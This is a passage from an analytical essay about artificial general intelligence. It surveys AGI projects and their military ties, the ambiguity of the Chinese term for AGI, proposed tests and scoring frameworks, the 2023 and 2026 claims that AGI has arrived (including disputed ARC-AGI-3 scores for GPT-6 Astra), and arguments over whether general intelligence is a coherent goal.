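The Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, in Beijing, came closer to declaring AGI its aim. It described brain-inspired intelligence as "the grand challenge for achieving Human-level Artificial Intelligence". Its long-term goal was to discover the principles of human intelligence and develop intelligent systems inspired by the brain. The survey rated it medium-sized, so the largest AGI project wholly inside a government in 2020 probably had no more than about 30 full-time staff.

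### Cognitive architectures at universities

Several of the best-known university projects in the survey were cognitive architectures, models of how the parts of a mind fit together. Their researchers mainly wanted to advance knowledge.

| Project | University | What its researchers said they were doing | Purpose in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | Michigan | Developing systems that "exhibit intelligent behavior" | Intellectual |
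| ACT-R | Carnegie Mellon | Explaining and simulating human cognition | Intellectual |
| LIDA | Memphis | Seeking "a full cognitive model of how minds work" | Intellectual and humanitarian |
| Sigma | Southern California | Combining the abilities needed for human-like intelligence | Intellectual and transhumanist |

None of these descriptions uses the term AGI. ACT-R is the furthest of the projects from it, because it is primarily a theory of human thinking. The main description on its website was entirely about academic research. Soar's researchers were more ambitious and wanted it to have all the basic capabilities needed to reproduce the full range of human cognitive abilities. A system that achieved this would be AGI on most definitions.

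LIDA builds on the psychologist Bernard Baars's Global Workspace Theory, in which many unconscious processes compete for attention and the winner's information becomes available to the rest of the mind. The survey classed LIDA as partly humanitarian because its researchers argued in one paper that robots need ethics to limit them to actions that benefit people. This is weak evidence of the project's purpose, since researchers can want robots to be safe without building them to help humanity.

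Sigma had the clearest links to the AGI community. It won awards at the AGI conferences in 2011 and 2012, and its leader, Paul Rosenbloom, hoped it would support virtual humans, robots and perhaps a new unified theory of human cognition. The survey recorded a transhumanist purpose for Sigma because Rosenbloom said in a 2013 interview that taking "the ethical high ground" might mean accepting that machines could eventually supersede people. In the same interview, he questioned whether superhuman general intelligence was possible.

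Other university researchers did say they were building AGI. Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University wanted his AERA project "to both understand the mind and build a practical AGI system". In Pakistan, a team at the COMSATS Institute of Information Technology was trying to build a "self-aware artificial general intelligence". Pei Wang described NARS, his reasoning system at Temple University, as a project to build a thinking machine, "also known as 'AGI'". In 2011 he suggested that NARS might reach human-level AI by 2021, but it did not.

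A complete model of how the mind's parts work together would be a large step towards designing AGI, so a survey of work that could lead to AGI can reasonably include cognitive architectures. However, NARS and AERA are much stronger examples than ACT-R of projects with AGI as a stated goal.

### Military connections

Six of the nine projects with military connections were cognitive architectures from American universities: Soar, ACT-R, LIDA, Sigma, CLARION and Leabra. The other three were Cyc and the two projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All nine except Cyc had a stated intellectual purpose.

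Fitzgerald and colleagues counted any military connection, however limited, even if it had nothing to do with AGI. Sigma, for example, reported research funding from the US Army, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Office of Naval Research. The Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence counted because its researchers had written a paper with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, and the China Brain Project counted because it had partnered with the same academy.

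A few projects had more practical links to the military. Cyc's company had a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military, and SoarTech, the company linked to Soar, heavily advertised military applications. IDA, an earlier system from LIDA's researchers, had helped the US Navy assign jobs. These uses could improve existing military work, but Fitzgerald and colleagues saw no sign that they would transform warfare.

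There were ten such projects in 2017. Three of them later became inactive, and the two Chinese projects acquired their military connections after 2017. One of the inactive projects, DSO-CA, modelled how the human brain processes information. It was based at Singapore's main defence research agency, so it was much closer to a military AGI project than a university laboratory with a Navy grant would be. It appears to have ended when its leader left.

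The figure of nine is best read as a minimum, because the researchers could not determine whether 61 other projects had military connections. They thought many of these probably had none. They could confirm the absence of military connections for only two projects: AERA, whose leader rejected them, and the Human Brain Project, whose EU funding required it to work for civil purposes.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also argue that militaries were not setting the projects' goals, because those goals matched the kind of institution each project belonged to. This is weak evidence, because a military can fund a university to study the mind for its own reasons, and the university's website will still describe the work as a contribution to knowledge. The small size of most of the projects and their modest applications are better evidence that no large military effort was behind them.

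None of this rules out secret work on AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention µBRAIN and CREATE, two programmes at DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, which dealt with brain-inspired computing and autonomous systems, with no mention of AGI. Such work could be an early step towards AGI, but so could almost any advanced AI research, so these programmes provide little evidence about whether anyone was aiming for it.

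### The Chinese term for AGI

The survey omits the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu founded in 2020 with government support. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched only in English, so they could easily have missed it. Its name alone would have made it a strong candidate for inclusion.

That name contains the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". The phrase can therefore refer to AGI or to AI with many uses, such as a chatbot that writes letters, translates and answers questions. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* uses a third translation, "general artificial intelligence", which keeps the ambiguity.

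If a policy refers to AGI, the Chinese government may be trying to match human intelligence, but if it refers to general-purpose AI, the government may just want Chinese companies to improve existing products. An English translator usually has to choose one meaning, and readers may not realise there was a choice.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think the ambiguity matters little. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for *The Diplomat*, they said that Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term to refer to the same concept as AGI. Their team has read thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often adding "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

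But a translator at the same centre translated the phrase as "general purpose AI" in another Chinese text, and noted that it could also mean AGI (CSET). The two positions are compatible if the meaning depends on the writer. The meaning is clear when a researcher adds "AGI" in brackets, but a government official who leaves it out may mean either, whatever researchers usually mean by the phrase.

### Whether governments say they want AGI

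Sources disagree about how far China's 2017 plan for AI development was concerned with AGI. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues thought the plan was mainly about narrow AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, describes it as the start of a consistent interest in AGI. It argues that the state, leading laboratories and companies are now working together towards AGI.

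Official documents from 2025 offer less support for the second view. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, issued that August, encourages almost every industry and part of society to adopt AI by 2035. It aims for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Existing kinds of AI could meet these targets without anyone building AGI, though the document also supports research into various approaches to AI.

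China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 comes closer to stating AGI as an aim. One sentence encourages innovation in areas such as AI agents and robots and calls for exploring ways to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* takes this phrase to mean AGI. One commenter notes that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and another argues that "general-purpose" is the better translation.

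The wording somewhat supports the AGI reading, because general-purpose AI was already in wide use by March 2026 and a government has more reason to explore paths to something that does not yet exist. But the sentence could also refer to the future development of an existing industry. Even if it means AGI, exploring paths to it is a weaker commitment than promising to build it, and the sentence includes no definition or deadline.

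Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* observes that official Chinese statements about AGI also tend to be more cautious than the American debate. American documents have also been ambiguous since President Trump's order of September 2026, because "super intelligence" in them can mean any AI.

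## Tests, scales and claims that AGI has been reached

Dozens of projects were aiming for AGI in 2020, but there was no agreed way to tell whether any of them had succeeded. Researchers had been proposing tests since 1950, and a survey presented at the 2020 AGI conference reviewed at least seven. In September 2026 the AGI Society wrote that there was still "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

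### The tests on offer in 2020

The oldest test is Alan Turing's imitation game, from 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. Since the judge can bring up any subject, a machine that passes probably has some breadth. But it also has to seem human, which may mean hiding abilities people lack, such as very fast multiplication. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was told to play a certain kind of person, but few people concluded that it was AGI.

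The coffee test, which comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The machine has to find the coffee, water, a mug and the coffee maker, and work out how to use them. This would demonstrate perception, dexterity and everyday knowledge, which a typed conversation does not test directly. But a robot trained in thousands of kitchens could pass without being able to do anything else, so passing would not demonstrate generality. Software without a body would fail however well it could reason, so the test does not suit definitions limited to cognitive tasks.

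Goertzel proposed the robot student test, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do, and earns a degree. This covers years of varied work, and it is the only one of these four tests designed mainly around learning. A language model's training data probably includes the textbooks, so the model could pass many exams without learning anything at the university. The test would measure learning only if much of the course material was new to the machine.

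Nils Nilsson's employment test, from 2005, measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. It anticipates the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter and shares some of its problems, such as how to count jobs. But Nilsson wanted researchers to pursue the test with general systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than with a separate program for each, and the Charter has no such condition. Machines could score highly, and replace a lot of labour, without any one of them being general.

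The survey also covered the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers cannot explain from its design. Modern neural networks make the test much easier than it was probably meant to be, because their designers can rarely trace why a model wrote a particular sentence.

### DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2023, replaced the single pass mark with a grid. One side of the grid is breadth. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other side is performance:

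| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
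| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Shah and colleagues later called the fourth level "Exceptional AGI". On this scale, ChatGPT was already an AGI in 2023, though only at the lowest level of AGI.

A general system qualifies for a level by performing at that level on most tasks, which produces some odd results if "most" means more than half. Suppose a system reaches the 90th percentile on 55 of 100 tasks and falls below the median on the other 45. It counts as an Expert AGI. If a new version falls below the median on six more tasks, it drops straight to Emerging, because it now reaches the median on only 49.

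Morris and colleagues left the choice of tasks to later work, so their levels are a way to describe test results rather than a test. They put autonomy on a separate scale, from AI used as a tool to AI acting as an independent agent, so the levels, unlike the Charter, do not require a system to be autonomous.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further and gave existing models a percentage score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of statistical work on intelligence tests and divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The paper's version has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The tests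 are adapted from those psychologists use on people.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
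| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tasks are mostly easy for people. One is to recall the main conflict in a film seen the previous weekend, and another is to count the people in a picture. The framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time, but they have to use their judgement and may reach different totals. Rewording the questions helps to catch a model that has trained on them.

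A third of the 30-point gain between the two models came from sight and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Neither model got any points for storing long-term memories or any of the four points for avoiding made-up facts.

The main objection to adding up the domain scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues raise themselves, is that a high total can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90% with no ability to store memories, and would then start every task with no memory of earlier ones. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but if that comparison is right, a sum is the wrong formula. Using the lowest domain score instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero and hide a great deal of progress. They recommend publishing the score for every domain, which avoids the problem, but without a single number it is harder to say whether a system is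 AGI.

Weighting the ten domains equally also favors memory, which takes up three of them and so counts three times as much as reasoning about new problems. It also makes speed count as much as mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

The pass mark is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The battery includes calculus, mental rotation of shapes and repeating a rhythm, and many people with degrees would lose points on some part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone highly proficient in every domain, not simply someone with a college degree. GPT-5 scored 57%, but that score doesn't show whether a system released a year later is AGI.

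### The claims of 2023

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made the first prominent claim that AGI was beginning to appear, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of GPT-4. They tested the model on tasks they thought were unlikely to have been in its training data, such as writing code to draw a unicorn, or explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They concluded that the model could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, and listed its failures in planning, arithmetic and learning from experience.

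The experiments in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" were informal, and outsiders could not repeat them on the same version of GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training data, so nobody outside the company could check how new the tasks were. Many people remember the paper's title better than its cautious conclusion.

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made a bolder claim that October in the essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its limits. According to Musser's summary, their evidence was that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

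Agüera y Arcas has since suggested that language matters so much to this argument because it is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Predicting the next word of any text takes grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world. In people, language is separate from other abilities, since someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or compose music, but he says language models have no such clean division.

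Language ability seems to make many other tasks possible, but the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues show that mastering language did not bring every other ability. GPT-4 earned 6 of 10 points for reading and writing but none for reasoning about new problems, and GPT-5 earned full marks for language but none for storing memories.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called this generation of models AGI, Bubeck and colleagues called it an incomplete version of AGI, Morris and colleagues placed it at the lowest level of AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues put it about a quarter of the way to AGI. They broadly agreed that the models could write fluently about almost anything and often failed at planning, and they disagreed mostly about what to call such a system.

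### What Brockman and Huang said in 2026

In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "We've achieved AGI", but research papers from the same period concluded otherwise (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). Huang had pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived*. Popularity is evidence that people find a system useful, but little evidence of how general it is.

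OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra*, he predicted that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and said "I think it might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

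When a reporter asked at a briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes this answer from The New Stack's report and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

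Brockman had been even less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun, and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". The AGI Society quotes a firmer remark, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and links it to this interview, but the published transcript does not contain those words.

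These remarks express a personal belief and a prediction about how people will later see this period. They are not a formal declaration by OpenAI, although some coverage treated them as one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* states that OpenAI "declared the AGI era on the strength of a 99.9% score". But the same outlet's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results at the launch and did not use the term AGI.

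That second article wrongly says that Brockman used the Charter's definition, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. That phrase comes from another OpenAI page, and the Charter's definition is about economically valuable work. The AGI Society found that Brockman had not specified any definition.

On 6 September, in a message congratulating OpenAI, Huang wrote without qualification that "AGI has arrived." Nvidia had made the more than 100,000 chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and it had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. His interest in the claim does not make it false, but he offered no definition or test by which anyone could check it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with what he had said in March, because if AGI already existed then, Astra could not have marked its arrival six months later.

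### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The strongest public evidence that Astra can learn came from ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzle test, released in March 2026. It uses 135 small turn-based games instead of still grids, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by trial. The test measures whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs.

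People can solve all the games, but the first leading models scored close to zero, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. By September, the best results before Astra's that Forlini lists were 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30% for Claude Opus 5. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, produced both results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, called a provider adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

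| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra generally did better when it reasoned for longer, apart from an unexplained dip at the low setting. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made little difference. The adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". There should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain presumably came from keeping more of the conversation. On the games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the small units of text that models process.

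OpenAI had been arguing for such a set-up since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

The score from the standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because that harness gives none of them special help. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The score with the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember their earlier moves without having to choose which to write down.

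With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level from those who completed it. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and Astra's result contradicts this. The AGI Society repeats the 96% figure without mentioning that it applies only to Astra with the adapter.

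In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that it too used a provider adapter. The test can therefore measure almost no further improvement in that set-up.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and does not claim that Astra has it. The games in the test are small, their rules never vary at random, and each has a fixed goal, whereas much of life has none of these properties. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. Contest entries only have to be good at the test, so a high score would not suggest that an entry could also draft a contract.

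### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the older tests and frameworks. It had only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, and it noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

It did list many newer results. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent works by typing commands, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These tests cover a much wider range of tasks than ARC-AGI-3, but most of them lack the human score that a definition of AGI would need for comparison. Without a trained office worker's score on OSWorld 2.0, for example, we can't tell whether 72.6%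 is above or below human level.

The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. The proof is better evidence of what OpenAI can build than of whether Astra itself is AGI, unless the definition lets several systems qualify together, as the Charter's plural "systems" seems to.

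### Disagreements that more testing could settle

Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, was surprisingly impressed by Astra. ARC Prize had found that the model wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this a vindication, since he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He thought the key question was how robust the ability was. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, and better results where a computer can check the answer.

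The scores fit his expectation only loosely. Astra did best on FrontierMath, where answers are easy to check. But even with tools, it scored only 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that also have definite answers. The tests also differ in difficulty, so a lower score on office work does not show that Astra is worse at it than people are.

Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, made a more specific prediction. He told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that he would eat his hat if researchers could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Legg's proposed test involves a similar search for weaknesses. Such a search would settle whether these weaknesses exist, but whether one is enough to disqualify a system depends on the definition. *Levels of AGI* allows many failures, while Legg's test allows only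 those that a typical person would share.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, argued that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra. Under the Charter, the obvious evidence would be a score on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of paid work in 44 occupations. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not report one for Astra. A high score would not show how autonomously Astra could do whole jobs, but without one the case that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work is incomplete.

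### Disagreements about what should count

Passing more tests would not answer some other objections. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet or use so much computing power on simple questions. It should be more compact than a human mind, have read far less, and still learn and reason better. Everyone agrees that Astra needed enormous amounts of text and computing, but not on whether that matters. Legg and Hutter would say that it does not, because they judge an agent by what it achieves. Bach's standard is also well above human level. ARC-AGI-3 addresses his objection only in part, because it measures how quickly Astra learned a game without accounting for what it had read beforehand.

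Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did nothing he could not do himself, though it worked faster. He also thought it lacked a creative spark. With the first remark he came close to conceding human-level ability on the tasks he tried, since a machine that can do what an experienced AI researcher can do, and do it faster, has met a higher standard than the median adult. His point about creativity matters more under definitions that include exceptional human achievement, such as Legg's full AGI, than under Legg's minimal AGI, which would require only the creativity of a typical person.

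Marcus's own standard is demanding. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about ten tasks, and they regard success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Some of the tasks are ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a short biography without inventing facts. Three others are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay and make a Nobel-worthy discovery.

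On launch day Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That already looked doubtful for some of them. One task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof, although the bet requires it for arbitrary proofs. Another is to learn almost any new video game within hours, and ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of new games, though very simple ones.

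In reply to Huang's September claim, Marcus said that Huang had provided "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question by "corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts part of this criticism but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write the ten-domain definition, which is based on a well-educated adult, but then switched to tasks that look more like superintelligence. The arithmetic supports Forrester, since only seven of the ten tasks are within reach of ordinary professionals, and a system that passes eight must therefore also do something worthy of a major prize. Marcus's complaint about Huang still holds, because Huang did not show that Astra met the easier standard either.

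The most important of these disputes is about memory. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, and said that AI agents had become far more useful once they could write things down. Brockman replied that whether a system stored its memories in the model or in a scratchpad was a detail, as long as it could learn from people and adapt to their needs. Hendrycks and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call using long contexts in place of lasting memory a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a serious weakness, and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

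Part of this is a factual question, because researchers could give a system with a scratchpad several weeks of work and see whether it improves as a new employee would. If it did, the remaining disagreement would be about definitions. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that nobody considers people less intelligent for using notebooks and calculators. Someone who still insisted that the learning had to happen inside the model would be defining AGI by how it works, which Goertzel tried to avoid by separating the goal from the method.

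## Whether AGI is a coherent and useful aim

Some critics think asking whether Astra is AGI has little point. Yann LeCun denies that any intelligence is general, and other writers argue that no test result could settle what the term means. Both objections concern the meaning of AGI. Other critics would oppose making AGI the main goal of AI research even if everyone agreed on a definition, because they think pursuing it does harm. The complaint that companies benefit from the term's vagueness is partly about its meaning but mostly about how people use it.

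### Whether any intelligence is general

LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025, shortly before he left Meta, that "there is no such thing as general intelligence." According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he called people's sense that their own intelligence is general an illusion. He said people "suck" at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through the many possible sequences of moves.

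He had made the point more mildly in a talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. Human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", he said, so Meta preferred the name Advanced Machine Intelligence. He still wanted systems that could learn how the world works, remember and plan. In January 2026 he said that training on text alone would never lead to "human-level intelligence" (Fortune, 2026). He therefore seems to accept human-level intelligence as a meaningful target and to object mainly to calling it general.

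Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, develop the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). People call humans general either because an average educated adult can do many things or because people can train for almost any job. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, since they define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever, plays much worse than a program that is not particularly difficult to write.

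The paper sorts definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them, and the second is the range of tasks. The table places some well-known definitions on these axes, following the paper's comments on those it discusses.

| Range of tasks | Can already do them | Can learn to do them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Hassabis's idea of a general system |
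| Anything important | – | Superhuman adaptable intelligence |
| Anything people can do | Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | Chollet's efficient learning |
| Important things people can do | OpenAI's Charter | Nilsson's machines that could learn any of thousands of jobs |

An agent can't score well on universal intelligence without learning, so it is debatable whether the measure emphasises ability over adaptation, as Goldfeder and colleagues think.

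They argue that a goal for the field should be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that existing definitions each fail at least one of these tests. They say definitions that cover every task are infeasible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning method works best for every problem. They add that a finite amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. They call definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because those abilities are not truly general. Their table of failures lists the Charter's definition twice, once as inconsistent and once as unmeasurable, and one of the entries credits it to *Levels of AGI* instead of OpenAI.

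Learning to read helps with law, medicine and history, so learning another task may take little extra energy. The argument about energy rests on the assumption that a system has to learn each task separately. Universal intelligence is also a scale with no minimum score for counting as intelligent, so it can rank real systems even if none could ever do well in every environment.

They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), meaning AI that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and to useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, and it still requires a comparison with humans. Learning speed also depends on what a system knew beforehand, which Chollet's formula is meant to account for.

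The range of tasks is unclear too. The paper's abstract limits the human tasks to important ones, but its formal definition includes all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "utility" for others to define because they think the choice makes little difference to their argument, though it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to tell whether a system was SAI.

They expect specialised systems to outperform broad ones, because a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably predict structures worse than one that does nothing else. Their main example is AlphaFold. But they allow that a broad system might keep up if it divides itself into specialised parts. Given that exception, it is hard to see how a broad system's success could count against their view, since they could attribute it to the specialised parts. They also think the new goal favours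 world models, which predict how the world will change and which LeCun's new company is trying to build.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun is "just plain incorrect" and has confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found people's invention of chess more striking than their weaknesses at playing it. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

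Hassabis's theoretical point proves little, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. A better reply is that generality comes in degrees, as Goertzel and Voss recognised long ago. A person is more general than AlphaFold, whatever fraction of all possible problems either can solve. That fraction matters little because endlessly many possible tasks are useless, and Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks from SAI for this reason.

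LeCun's objection therefore applies only to absolute generality, which Chollet had already rejected as a goal. It is no reason to think that a machine with a person's range of abilities would be impossible or not worth building.

### Whether evidence could settle what AGI means

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that disputes over concepts such as art and democracy can be endless and still reasonable, with well-informed people making good arguments on each side. Two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils usually agree on what "oils" means and can examine the paint, but if they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they may be disagreeing about what should count as art.

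He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. There are no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, others on direction or spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to convert everyone else. No result could settle the matter, because the supporters disagree about what good play is.

Gallie set out seven conditions for such a concept. AGI meets some of them much more clearly than others:

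| Condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The term credits something with an achievement that people value | Partly. Laboratories treat AGI as an achievement, but Gubrud used the term in a warning |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as range, skill, autonomy and speed of learning |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes. Chollet puts learning first, and OpenAI's Charter puts paid work first |
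| The achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict | Yes. Fluent chatbots made conversation seem less important and lasting memory more so |
| Each side knows that others use the term differently | Mostly, although Huang announced AGI without mentioning any definition |
| All uses derive from an original example whose authority everyone accepts | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses sustains or improves the achievement | Possibly, since rival definitions have led to more exact tests |

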